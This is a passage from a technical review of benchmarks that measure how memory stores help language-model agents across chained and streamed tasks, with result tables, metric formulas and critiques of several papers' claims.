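The designers also deliberately corrupted some stored records, at several rates, and measured the harm as the success rate with clean memory minus the success rate with corrupted memory. The fact store depended heavily on how it extracted facts, so two systems called "structured fact store" can differ more than two systems with different names. An early version used hand-written patterns, which found nothing outside their original domain until the designers added more. A version that extracted facts with a language model worked without such tuning, but it let in stale records more readily and lost 60 points of accuracy in one domain.

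The last of MERIT's measures puts a price on all this. Cost-Adjusted Marginal Utility divides the success that a memory adds by the money it adds, with the agent without memory as the baseline:

$$\text{CAMU} = \frac{S_{\text{memory}} - S_{\text{none}}}{C_{\text{memory}} - C_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $S$ is the success rate and $C$ the cost per episode, including the store's own model calls. Replaying the full history was accurate but never added the most success per dollar. In each domain, the best alternative added 2.7 to 3.9 times as much. The ratio can mislead when the denominator is small or negative. In an early version where extraction cost nothing, the fact store made one domain cheaper to run than with no memory, which makes the denominator negative and gives a helpful memory a negative score.

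### Subtasks that depend on earlier ones

Most of the difficulty in MERIT lies in the memory. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets harder tasks, in series where each subtask depends on earlier ones. An agent buys six compatible products in a row, plans a trip for a group whose members join one at a time, answers a research question condition by condition, or works through the lemmas of a mathematics or physics paper up to its main result. The memory store carries over from one subtask to the next and starts empty for each new series.

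For example, a traveller called Jasmine wants her second-day breakfast to cost within 10% of Rebecca's third-day lunch and to have a better rating. The agent has to find that lunch ($48, rated 2.9), work out a price range of $43.20 to $52.80, and search for restaurants. An agent with a short summary from the memory system MemGPT chose a $45 breakfast rated 3.2, which met both conditions, while an agent with the full history of about 20,000 characters chose a $19 breakfast, which was below the range.

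Du's survey reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo drop to 40–60% on this benchmark. He and colleagues' results don't bear this out. These are the success rates for some of their systems, where success means a fully correct bundle or plan, or a correct final answer:

| Success rate (%) | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
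| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 12 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 60 | 19 |
| GPT-5-mini with Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini with ReasoningBank | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 35 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini with embedding search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

The systems' averages over the five columns range from 9% to 20%. Only physics, which has twenty problems, has success rates in the range that Du gives, though some partial-progress scores also fall within it. The survey also says that replacing an active memory agent with a plain long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. No system in the paper reaches 80% success in any environment. The survey also has the direction of the difference wrong, since the memory agents averaged 12–14%, slightly less than the same model reading its full history.

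Later runs gave similar results. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) reports that its own method scored 27% on search, 29% on mathematics and 55% on physics, but still close to zero on travel. In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), Zhan, Zhou and colleagues compared their company's product with three alternatives. Their product averaged 20.5% and the next best 13.6%, on samples as small as twenty tasks. All four systems scored zero on travel, and together they completed one shopping bundle in 600 attempts.

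These low scores are weaker evidence of poor memory than they seem. GPT-5-mini with its full history got 58% of individual purchases right. If the six purchases in a bundle were independent, it would complete the whole bundle about 4% of the time ($0.58^6 \approx 0.04$). The observed rate was 1%, so most of the drop from 58% comes from requiring all six purchases to be right. Some failures also involve no forgetting, as when GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable face cream it opened, for $19.99, without looking at the cheaper one further down the list. The main results lack a memory-free control, so it's unclear how much any of the memory stores contributed.

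One of He and colleagues' follow-up experiments does isolate the use of information. They sorted the travel constraints by the number of dependency links behind each one and tested an agent that had the entire history in context. Counting only cases where the earlier constraints were right, the agent satisfied 48% of constraints with no links and 15% of those with four. Since the agent had the full history, the decline wasn't caused by the memory store but by the agent losing track of information it had.

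An agent can also carry an early mistake unchanged through a chain of subtasks. One research question asks for a scientist, and its first subtask is to identify a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones. The agent answered "Barack Obama", who meets that condition but is not a scientist. It then kept the name through the remaining conditions, about a paper and an award in geobiology, and gave it as the final answer with 95% confidence.

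### Values, and perhaps methods

Neither MERIT nor Mem2ActBench requires a distilled skill. The answer key for a Mem2ActBench item is a list of argument values, and in two of MERIT's domains, a memory store that records only facts scores close to the maximum. An agent that does well on these tests can retrieve a value and use it, which are separate abilities, but it may still have to work out how to process a refund from scratch every time.

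MemoryArena aims higher. He and colleagues set it apart from Mem2ActBench, which in their view tests the retrieval of facts and parameters, and want to measure whether agents "acquire new skills" from earlier subtasks. Most of what the tasks demand is more modest:

| Environment | What a later subtask needs from earlier ones | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Features of earlier purchases, such as a compact soundbar; the prompt itself states the compatibility rules | Value |
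| Travel | Another traveller's restaurant, hotel, price or rating | Value |
| Search | Names and findings from earlier queries | Value |
| Mathematics and physics | Results of earlier lemmas, and possibly the technique behind them | Value, possibly method |

The last row is the only one where an agent could reuse a method. After bounding one algorithm's error, it could apply the same argument to the next algorithm. But the dataset's notes on the questions, such as "Need to recall the answer from Question 2", describe recalling a value.

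The results from ReasoningBank, a system that stores distilled strategies instead of records, support the same conclusion. ReasoningBank should have done well on mathematics if formal reasoning benefited from stored methods, but it solved 13% of the 40 problems, compared with 25% for embedding search over raw records, a difference of about five problems. In one published case, the task was to bound the worst-case loss of an algorithm's final output. The agent reached the wrong bound when ReasoningBank supplied general advice about uniform convergence, a standard tool for such proofs, and the right one when MemGPT supplied the bound from an earlier question.

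He and colleagues also tried to approximate a perfect memory by giving agents the correct outcomes of all earlier subtasks, along with short workflows that a model had distilled from them. Success rose by 1.6 percentage points in shopping, 5 in travel, 5 in search and 16 in mathematics. Even with this near-ideal memory, agents failed most of these tasks. The large gain in mathematics could have come from either the outcomes or the workflows, since agents received both together.

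## Streams of similar tasks (Evo-Memory)

MemoryArena chains subtasks so that each one needs a result from those before it. A stream test instead gives the agent dozens or hundreds of separate tasks of the same general kind, and the agent may save something after each one. Later tasks seldom require a value from an earlier one, so if the agent outscores one without memory, the gain should come more from reusing methods than from recalling facts.

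Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, call the retrieval of earlier facts "conversational recall" and the use of earlier strategies on new tasks "experience reuse". Their example is an agent that has solved $2x^2 + 3x - 1 = 0$. With conversational recall, it can give the two solutions again when someone asks for them. With experience reuse, it remembers that the formula

$$x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a}$$

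solves any equation of this form, and applies it to, say, $3x^2 - 5x + 1 = 0$.

The example leaves out an agent that stored the worked solution and repeats it line by line with the new coefficients, which also solves the new equation, by example reuse. A language model could also solve the equation with an empty store, because it learned the quadratic formula in training. Both problems also affect the benchmark.

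### Turning a dataset into a stream

Wei and colleagues describe an agent as four parts, $(F, U, R, C)$: the model, the update of the store, the retrieval, and the construction of the context. The first three work as in Du's equations, and $C$ turns what the agent retrieved into the text that the model reads:

$$\hat{y}_t = F(C(x_t, R(M_t, x_t)))$$

Keeping $C$ separate is useful because two systems can retrieve the same entries, but one may paste them into the prompt whole while the other summarizes them briefly. The agent then updates its store with an entry that combines the task, the output $\hat{y}_t$ and the feedback. Wei and colleagues call the three stages search, synthesis and evolution.

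Evo-Memory turns an existing dataset into a stream by fixing the order of its items and letting the agent update its memory after each one. The agent sees whether it succeeded but not the correct answer. Four of the datasets are interactive: ALFWorld (134 household tasks), BabyAI (112 navigation tasks on a grid), ScienceWorld (90 simulated science experiments) and PDDL (60 planning problems). The others need only one reply per item and include two AIME mathematics contests of 30 problems each, 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), exam questions in three subjects from MMLU-Pro, and 750 tool-use requests (ToolBench).

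The items in an Evo-Memory stream come from ordinary benchmarks, which test each item separately. Wei and colleagues write that earlier tasks in the stream supply essential information or strategies for later ones, but the way the stream is built doesn't guarantee this. How much an agent can reuse depends on how repetitive the dataset is.

Before Evo-Memory, *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on similar streams, shuffling seven datasets and giving one bit of feedback per answer. Its best single-agent method stored only the answers marked correct and added the most similar ones to the prompt for each new question. In medical diagnosis, where the agent chooses among 49 conditions, this raised average accuracy across three models from 53% to 71%. The stronger GPT-4o improved from 71% to 92%. Storing wrong answers lowered accuracy, sometimes below that of the plain model,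 even though the prompt labelled them as wrong. Evo-Memory's description of StreamBench as mainly a test of factual retention seems too harsh, because the store doesn't contain a new patient's diagnosis. But similar cases with their labels may be enough for the agent to make that diagnosis without a distilled skill.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) controlled how tasks relate to one another in *LifelongAgentBench* by labelling each task with the elementary skills it needs, drawn from sets such as 22 features of the database language SQL or 29 operating-system commands. If the skills two tasks share make up fractions $a_m$ and $a_n$ of their respective lists, their relatedness is the harmonic mean $2a_m a_n/(a_m + a_n)$. For example, two queries that need three and four skills, with two in common, score $4/7$, or about 0.57. Researchers could use these labels to build a stream of tasks with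 a known amount of overlap, but the main experiments vary the number of replayed trajectories instead.

Replaying the most recent successes raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.19 to 0.78 on database tasks. Most of that gain came with the first four trajectories, which the harness selected by recency, not by similarity. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, scored 0.74 without replay and at most 0.76 with it. The Llama model was probably learning how to operate the test, such as how to format and submit an answer, which Qwen2.5-7B could already do. A gain in a stream can therefore come from learning the interface, which is neither a stored fact about a task nor much of a skill. Qwen2.5-32B did worse with replay than without. In the knowledge-graph environment, where trajectories are long, replaying sixteen of them exhausted the available memory.

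### How ExpRAG and ReMem work

Wei and colleagues compared existing memory systems with two of their own, the simpler of which is ExpRAG. Suppose, in an invented ALFWorld example, that the agent has put a clean mug on a shelf and now has to put a clean plate on a table. ExpRAG runs an embedding search over the stored tasks and pastes the four nearest to the new instruction into the prompt, each with its goal, its sequence of actions and whether it succeeded. The agent sees that in the mug task it went to the counter, took the mug, cleaned it at the sink and moved it to the shelf. It then does the plate task, and the harness appends the new attempt to the store. ExpRAG never summarises or merges stored attempts. It is essentially StreamBench's best single-agent method, extended from single answers to whole trajectories.

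ReMem starts from the same kind of retrieval but lets the agent choose among three operations at every step. *Think* writes out reasoning about the task, *Refine* works on the memory, and *Act* carries out a command. The agent can think and refine any number of times, and the step ends when it acts. Wei and colleagues describe refining as exploiting useful experiences, pruning noise and reorganising the memory.

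The published prompt for interactive tasks is narrower than that description. It allows the agent only one memory operation, which is to list the numbers of retrieved experiences to remove. For example, an agent cleaning a plate might remove a record of heating an egg. The prompt has no command for writing down a general lesson, so here ReMem adds only a better choice of examples and more room to reason about them than ExpRAG has.

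### The scores in November 2025

The models tested are now well behind current ones, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the absolute scores. The table gives success rates averaged over the four interactive environments. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions and saves nothing between tasks. ExpRecent gives the agent condensed records of the most recent tasks, whether or not they resemble the current one.

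| Average success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| History | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| ReAct | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ExpRecent | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| ExpRAG | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| ReMem | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

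With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost half of the rise from 0.24 to 0.78 comes from plain history rather than from ReMem's memory. "History" probably means the actions and observations so far in the current task, because the published prompt has a section of that name containing them. If so, the step from 0.24 to 0.49 has nothing to do with earlier tasks. Wei and colleagues measure ReMem's gains from the history row, and on that baseline the gain is 29 points for ReMem and 14 for ExpRAG.

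Some of ReMem's lead over ExpRAG may also come from the extra reasoning. ReAct, which has no memory of other tasks, scored 0.75 on the planning problems, compared with 0.72 for ExpRAG. Testing a version of ReMem that could reason but not prune would show how much the pruning contributes. On the other three models, ReMem's average is at most four points above the higher of ExpRAG's and ExpRecent's.

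ReMem also cut the average number of steps on ALFWorld from 22.6 to 11.5, as one would expect if the agent no longer wandered around the house. Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation, because a step can contain any number of thoughts and refinements before its one action.

Gains on the single-turn datasets were much smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 without memory, 0.59 with ExpRAG and 0.58 with ReMem. ReMem solved about four of the thirty AIME problems in each year, no more than the baseline. ExpRAG raised Claude's score on the science questions from 0.55 to 0.70 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.48 to 0.42, so neither result supports a general conclusion. The steadiest improvement was in tool use, where ExpRAG raised Claude's accuracy in choosing APIs from 0.76 to 0.88. A stored solution to a similar request contains the name of the API it called, so value recall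 could account for much of that gain.

### Examples, workflows and failures

Agent Workflow Memory, which distills routines, did no better than plain history on any of the four models. ExpRAG, which keeps solved examples whole, beat it on all four. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which maintains a running sheet of strategies, also scored close to plain history with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.49 or 0.50. Storing whole examples therefore worked better than distilling routines or strategies, although the benchmark was meant to reward strategies over stored records.

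This may mean that distillation removes details the agent needs. ExpeL's results hinted at this in 2023, when trajectories alone did better than lessons alone on ALFWorld. Or the workflows may have been poor, since the method was developed for websites and Wei and colleagues adapted it to household chores. ExpRAG's advantage over the workflow method doesn't extend to every kind of task, since a later comparison on API calls (below) had the opposite result.

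What happened when the experimenters stored failures along with successes also suggests imitation. On ALFWorld with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG fell from 0.59 to 0.25, slightly below plain history. A failed attempt with the label "failure" ought to be useful to an agent that draws lessons, because it shows what to avoid. It is harmful to an agent that copies whatever the prompt contains. StreamBench's wrong answers did the same kind of damage. ReMem, which can strike out bad examples, held up better: it rose slightly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lost about 8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. (With Claude, ExpRAG lost nothing on ALFWorld but dropped from 0.46 to 0.27 on ScienceWorld, so the damage isn't uniform.)

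### Gains follow similarity

Wei and colleagues measured the similarity of tasks in each dataset by the average distance of the tasks' embeddings from the dataset's centre. ReMem's gain over history was larger in datasets with more similar tasks (correlation of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They conclude that recurring task structure helps memory reuse and generalisation.

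This implies "reuse" but not "generalisation". ALFWorld has six categories of task, all of which appear in the streams that *EASE* (2026), a paper on curating skills, uses for its tests. With 134 tasks, an average category has about 22, so after the early part of the stream the agent can usually find a solved task of the same category. It can then repeat the same steps with a different object, such as a plate instead of a mug. An agent with a written procedure for cleaning things would do equally well, and so would one with a transferable habit of checking what state an object must be in before putting it away. All three agents do better when tasks are similar, so the correlation can't distinguish between them.

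The correlation of 0.56 also rests on only about ten datasets, too few for it to reach the conventional threshold for significance. ALFWorld and PDDL, which Wei and colleagues single out as having similar tasks, are interactive, while AIME-25 and GPQA, which they call diverse, need a single reply. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect task length rather than similarity.

Evo-Memory has no matched raw-trajectory control and no test on a category missing from the stream. SkillEvolBench compares skills with raw trajectories, and AgentCL builds streams in which the experimenter controls the relation between tasks. *EvoMemBench* (2026) adds that Evo-Memory doesn't separate the demand for knowledge from the demand for execution.

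### Changing the order

In a stream, the order of tasks determines what the store contains when each task arrives. Wei and colleagues ran ALFWorld and ScienceWorld from easy to hard and from hard to easy. ExpRAG's average success was 0.57 with the easy tasks first and 0.69 with the hard tasks first. ReMem's was 0.77 and 0.81, a difference that could be chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that successes on harder tasks transfer better. This may simply be because a solved hard task often contains an easy one, in which case an agent that only copies would also gain more from starting with the hard tasks.

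The order of tasks can also change which method ranks first. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) changed only the order of five learning episodes, keeping the episodes themselves, the test episodes and the random seeds the same. SkillOpt ranked first in the original order, SkillBoost in the reversed order, and Consolidated Memory in another order. In StreamBench, Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same across five shuffles of much longer streams. The length of the stream may explain the difference, since luck is less likely to average out over only five episodes.

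Grouping similar tasks together doesn't necessarily help. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes agents that use memory to predict what the environment will return next. On ALFWorld, their predictions were 38.0% accurate with similar tasks grouped and 42.4% accurate with the tasks shuffled, perhaps because a shuffled stream fills the memory with varied examples sooner. These figures don't measure how often the agents completed the tasks.

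A method that rewrites its notes after every task is at particular risk, since the last few tasks can dominate the final version. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) reports a test of this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The experimenters shuffled the training stream, froze the resulting store and tested it. The scores of both ExpeL and a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet varied with the task order. The paper reports that adding a controller that could reject an update made the scores higher and steadier.

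### Measuring more than the average

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, object to judging an evolving store by a single figure, whether that is average success over the stream or accuracy at the end. Two stores can reach the same average while one keeps improving and the other peaks early and decays. Their framework, SeqMem-Eval, reports these measures:

| Measure | How it works |
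|---|---|
| Online accuracy | Share of stream tasks solved, each with the store as it was at the time |
| Peak-to-end drop | Highest running average minus the final one |
| Minimum-to-end recovery | Final running average minus the lowest |
| Held-out accuracy and trend | Accuracy on held-out tasks, and its slope as the store grows |
| Backward transfer | Change in accuracy on an old task after $t$ more updates |
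| Immediate validity | The same change after a single update |
| Forgetting | Best accuracy on an old task so far, minus accuracy after $t$ updates |
| Cost | Tokens and running time |

Held-out accuracy is the most direct evidence of reuse, and the gains from the stream often disappeared on held-out tasks. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when memory is added to the small model Qwen3-8B. The G-Memory system links past tasks and lessons in a graph.

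| Change from no memory | API calls, stream | API calls, held out | ALFWorld, stream | ALFWorld, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRAG | +2.5 | −6.1 | not run | not run |
| Agent Workflow Memory | +9.4 | −2.8 | −1.5 | −16.7 |
| G-Memory | +16.3 | −0.3 | +10.0 | −4.2 |
| ExpeL, one attempt per task | +6.1 | −1.1 | +6.4 | −16.7 |
| ExpeL, up to three attempts | +17.5 | +5.5 | +26.4 | −12.5 |

The held-out tasks came from the same datasets in the same mix of categories, so this was an easy test of generalisation. ALFWorld's held-out set has only 24 tasks, so each is worth 4 points, but none of the four methods beat the empty store. The last row also shows that retries can account for much of a stream score. With one attempt per task instead of three, ExpeL's gain on the ALFWorld stream shrinks from 26 points to 6. On API calls, workflows beat ExpRAG during the stream, the reverse of Evo-Memory's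 ranking, and the larger model MiniMax-M2.7 gave the same result.

Stores transferred even less well to other kinds of task. Dong and colleagues tested stores built on the competition problems of MATH500 on two AIME contests and on physics questions. The stores gave small, unreliable gains on AIME. All of them hurt performance in physics, including those that held synthesised insights. Dong and colleagues conclude that retrieving single instances, as ExpRAG does, offers "limited abstraction". That is a fair reading of ExpRAG's results, but the distilled methods did little better on held-out tasks despite their abstraction.

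Several of the other measures need a control that their definitions leave out. On HumanEval with Qwen3-8B, six of the eight methods reached their lowest running average in the last 1% of the stream. Stores that work so differently are unlikely to decay at the same time, so the later problems were probably harder. A drop from peak to end could come from a decaying store or from harder problems, and telling them apart requires the memory-free agent's running average for comparison.

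Immediate validity was often below 5 points, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign of shallow updates. But their versions of Agent Workflow Memory and single-attempt ExpeL could hardly score well on this measure. Both save nothing after a failure, so a second try at a failed task differs from the first only by chance, and a task the agent has already solved leaves no room for improvement.

Forgetting has a bias that grows with time. Its formula is

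$$F(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\Big[\max_{\tau' \in [\tau,\,\tau+t]} \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau'}) - \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+t})\Big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the stream. Imagine a question that the model answers correctly half the time at random, whatever is in its store. Checked twice, it shows an average forgetting of 0.25, and checked five times, 0.47, because the best of several tries improves with the number of tries. The models in these experiments did answer with some randomness. Part of the reported growth in forgetting is thus to be expected even from a store that never changes, and running the same checks on such a store would show how much.

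A case from the engineering questions gives better evidence that stores lose useful content. In this set-up, ExpeL keeps at most 20 written rules alongside its solved examples. The stream moved from heat and thermodynamics to electrical engineering. Dong and colleagues tested one held-out question, about steam condensing in an uninsulated pipe, at nine checkpoints. While the store held between one and six rules about heat, the model answered correctly four times out of five. After new rules had replaced the last of these, it was wrong all four times. Yet the solved examples the agent retrieved remained relevant, and their similarity to the question rose from 0.68 to 0.75.

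This is only one question, picked to illustrate a failure. But it comes closer to separating the effect of examples from that of distilled rules than any average in Evo-Memory, because the rules disappeared while good examples stayed in the prompt. A planned experiment would delete the heat rules from a copy of the store, leave everything else unchanged, and run all 96 held-out engineering questions with both the original and the copy.

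## The same agent with and without its memory (AgentCL and Continual Learning Bench)

An agent can score well on a task stream because its model is good, and its score can rise along the stream because the later tasks are easier. Neither result proves that the agent learned. The memory-free control addresses both problems by running the same agent with its store wiped before every task. The gain is the agent's score with the store intact minus its score in this control. The subtraction cancels out whatever makes a task easy or hard for that agent.

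Suppose, in an invented test, that two agents each handle 100 refunds:

| | Solved without store | Solved with store | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a strong model | 80 | 84 | 4 | 4/20 = 20% |
| Agent with a weaker model | 40 | 64 | 24 | 24/60 = 40% |

A shop should pick the first agent because it solves 20 more refunds. The second agent should be more interesting to someone studying memory, because its memory accounts for 24 solved refunds, compared with 4 for the first.

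The last column divides the gain by the room for improvement, because an agent that already solves 80 refunds can gain at most 20. If the strong agent had reached 90, it would have captured 50% of its possible gain and ranked above the weaker agent in this column, even though its store would have added only 10 refunds, compared with 24 for the weaker agent's store.

### Six environments with something to discover

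Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built the streams in *Continual Learning Bench* from scratch because the problems in existing benchmarks are designed to be independent. (Evo-Memory chained existing problems, and its gains depended on how similar the problems happened to be.) Each of their six environments has a hidden structure that a model can't know from training and can work out only from feedback. The agent works in an unfamiliar codebase, monitors a radio band, forecasts disease outbreaks, queries a database, plays poker or predicts sales. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each environment.

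In the database environment, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column that marks verified purchases is called "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

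Asawa and colleagues call an agent stateful if it can use its history and stateless if it starts every question afresh. The gain on question $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

If the stateless agent needs twelve queries for some question, it earns 3/15 = 0.2. If the stateful agent already knows the column names and needs only three, it earns 0.8, for a gain of 0.6. To compare environments with different rewards, the benchmark averages over the stream and divides by the room for improvement, as in the refund table:

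$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

It also reports a normalized reward, which replaces each system's own stateless score with that of one fixed system, GPT-5.4 with no history. Zero therefore means "as good as GPT-5.4 without memory". These are eight of the twelve systems tested:

| Memory | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
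|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each question | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $63 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $32 |
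| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15 |

The two notepad rows show the pattern from the refund example in real results. GPT-5.4 has the higher reward, but Sonnet 4.6 has more than twice the gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned something, but its reward with memory was still lower than GPT-5.4's without memory.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE, and for the notepad with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored higher than the full history on both reward (−0.2% against −5.6%) and gain (9.4% against 6.2%), though the margins of error overlap. Mem0 matched the full history on gain with the same model and at the same cost, and their difference in reward is within the margin of error.

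The best system captured only a quarter of the possible gain. Learning was clear in sales prediction and the radio band, but performance was nearly the same with and without history in poker, the codebase and the disease studies. No system learned much in the disease studies, where the agents seem to have followed spurious correlations. In other tasks, agents kept wrong early beliefs despite feedback that contradicted them, or gave too much weight to the latest observation. The tested models are no longer the newest, so current agents would probably do better.

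### A gain can come from a worse baseline

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad has a puzzling pair of scores, a reward of 3.5% and a gain of 18.2%. The formulas suggest an explanation. If one treats the averages as though they came from a single environment, the stateless score $b$ follows from the reward $\hat r$ and the gain $\hat g$ as $b = (\hat r - \hat g)/(1 - \hat g)$. This gives about −4% for Sonnet with full history and −18% for Sonnet with the notepad. The model is the same and neither version remembers earlier questions, so the notepad itself probably makes the agent worse within a question. Part of its gain would then be recovery from a handicap that the notepad created. (The calculation is rough, and the margins of error are several points wide.)

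PAST-Bench, discussed below, contains a clearer case. It tested a rule that blocks certain answers until the agent has read its memory. The gain from memory rose from 0.13 to 0.17, the largest of any single change tested, but the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The score without memory must have fallen further, from 0.53 to 0.38, which makes sense if the rule tells an agent to consult a memory it doesn't have. Ranking designs by gain alone would put this one first, so a gain needs to be reported with the two scores used to calculate it.

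### Planned reuse and accidental reuse

A low gain is also ambiguous, because the memory may be poor or the earlier tasks may contain nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by controlling how the tasks in a stream relate to each other. In its compositional streams, earlier tasks are designed to produce partial solutions, evidence or workflows that later tasks can use. Its naive streams don't guarantee this. To give an invented example, an early task in a compositional coding stream might be to write a function that parses dates, and a later task might be to write one that sorts invoices by date, which can call the first. The comparison covers coding, research and language tasks.

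The compositional streams distinguished memory designs more clearly than the naive streams, which did little to separate them. If every design gets roughly the same small gain on an ordinary stream, the ranking is mostly luck, and a developer could discard a good design because the test contained nothing for it to reuse. Shu and colleagues also found that on naive streams and held-out tasks, gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents worse.

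What the compositional streams distinguish is mainly plasticity, one of three properties that researchers borrow from work on neural networks that learn continually. Plasticity is the ability to benefit from new experience, stability is the ability to keep that benefit as more experience arrives, and generalization is the ability to extend it to new tasks. Benchmarks define them differently. With a memory-free control, one consistent set of definitions is

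$$\text{Plasticity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(x_i; M_{i-1}) - s(x_i; \varnothing)\big]$$

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(x_i; M_N) - s(x_i; M_i)\big]$$

$$\text{Generalization} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\big[s(x; M_N) - s(x; \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $s(x; M)$ is the score on task $x$ with store $M$, $M_i$ is the store after the $i$-th of $N$ tasks, $\varnothing$ is an empty store and $H$ is a set of held-out tasks. A stability of zero means that the agent's score did not drop between finishing a task and finishing the stream. Shu and colleagues report accuracy on a first pass through the tasks, on a second pass and on held-out tasks, which correspond roughly to the three properties. The second pass is the weakest evidence of skill, because the store may already hold the solution to the task the agent is repeating.

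Other papers use the same words for quite different quantities. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a test for coding agents, defines plasticity as the average success rate on each task immediately after the agent has processed it:

$$\text{CL-Plasticity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,i}$$

It then combines plasticity with stability in a harmonic mean. It doesn't subtract a baseline, so an agent with no memory that solves 80% of the tasks gets a plasticity of 0.8 without learning anything, and it can't lose stability by forgetting.

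Asawa and colleagues do use gains, but they split them at the points where the environment changes, such as the database migration. They define stability as the gain on the first question after a change, before the agent gets any feedback on it, and plasticity as the gain on the questions after that. Under the three formulas above, their stability is closer to generalization than to retention. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, although its overall gain was among the best. It learned each version of an environment but carried little into the next. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information.

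### Do recall and procedure improve together?

One overall gain can't show what kind of memory produced it. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scores four abilities separately, using 204 episodes in 26 families of related tasks. Every episode starts with an empty context, so anything the agent carries over must come from its memory store.

| Ability | Families | What a later episode requires |
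|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5 | Recover one stored fact or rule and apply it |
| Procedural reuse | 8 | Carry out a stored technical workflow, in order and with the right tools |
| Information gathering | 6 | Realise that a stored reference is relevant and consult it |
| Update | 7 | Use a corrected fact or procedure without falling back on the old one |

The first row is close to value recall, and the second is close to a task-specific procedure. For information gathering, the designers put the reference into the store themselves, so the test doesn't measure whether the agent saves it. They also add a generic default that produces a plausible but wrong answer if the agent doesn't look up the reference.

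Each test episode runs once with access to what earlier episodes stored and once without, with the same prompt, tools, grader and random seed. Seven models took the test in Nous Research's Hermes harness, three times each. The table gives the gain on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Memory | Procedural reuse | Information gathering | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
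| Kimi K2.6 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Memory improved every model's score more in recall than in procedure, with average gains of 0.30 and 0.10. The scores without memory were almost equal (0.47 and 0.48), so a difference in room for improvement doesn't explain the larger gain in recall.

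Across the seven models, gains in recall and gains in procedure are only weakly correlated, at about 0.36. That correlation depends on GPT-5.4, which has the largest gain in both, and without it the figure is −0.13. Kimi K2.6 ties for the second-largest gain in recall but has the smallest in procedure. Seven models are too few to establish that the two gains are unrelated, but a designer who measures only recall can't assume that procedure will improve as well.

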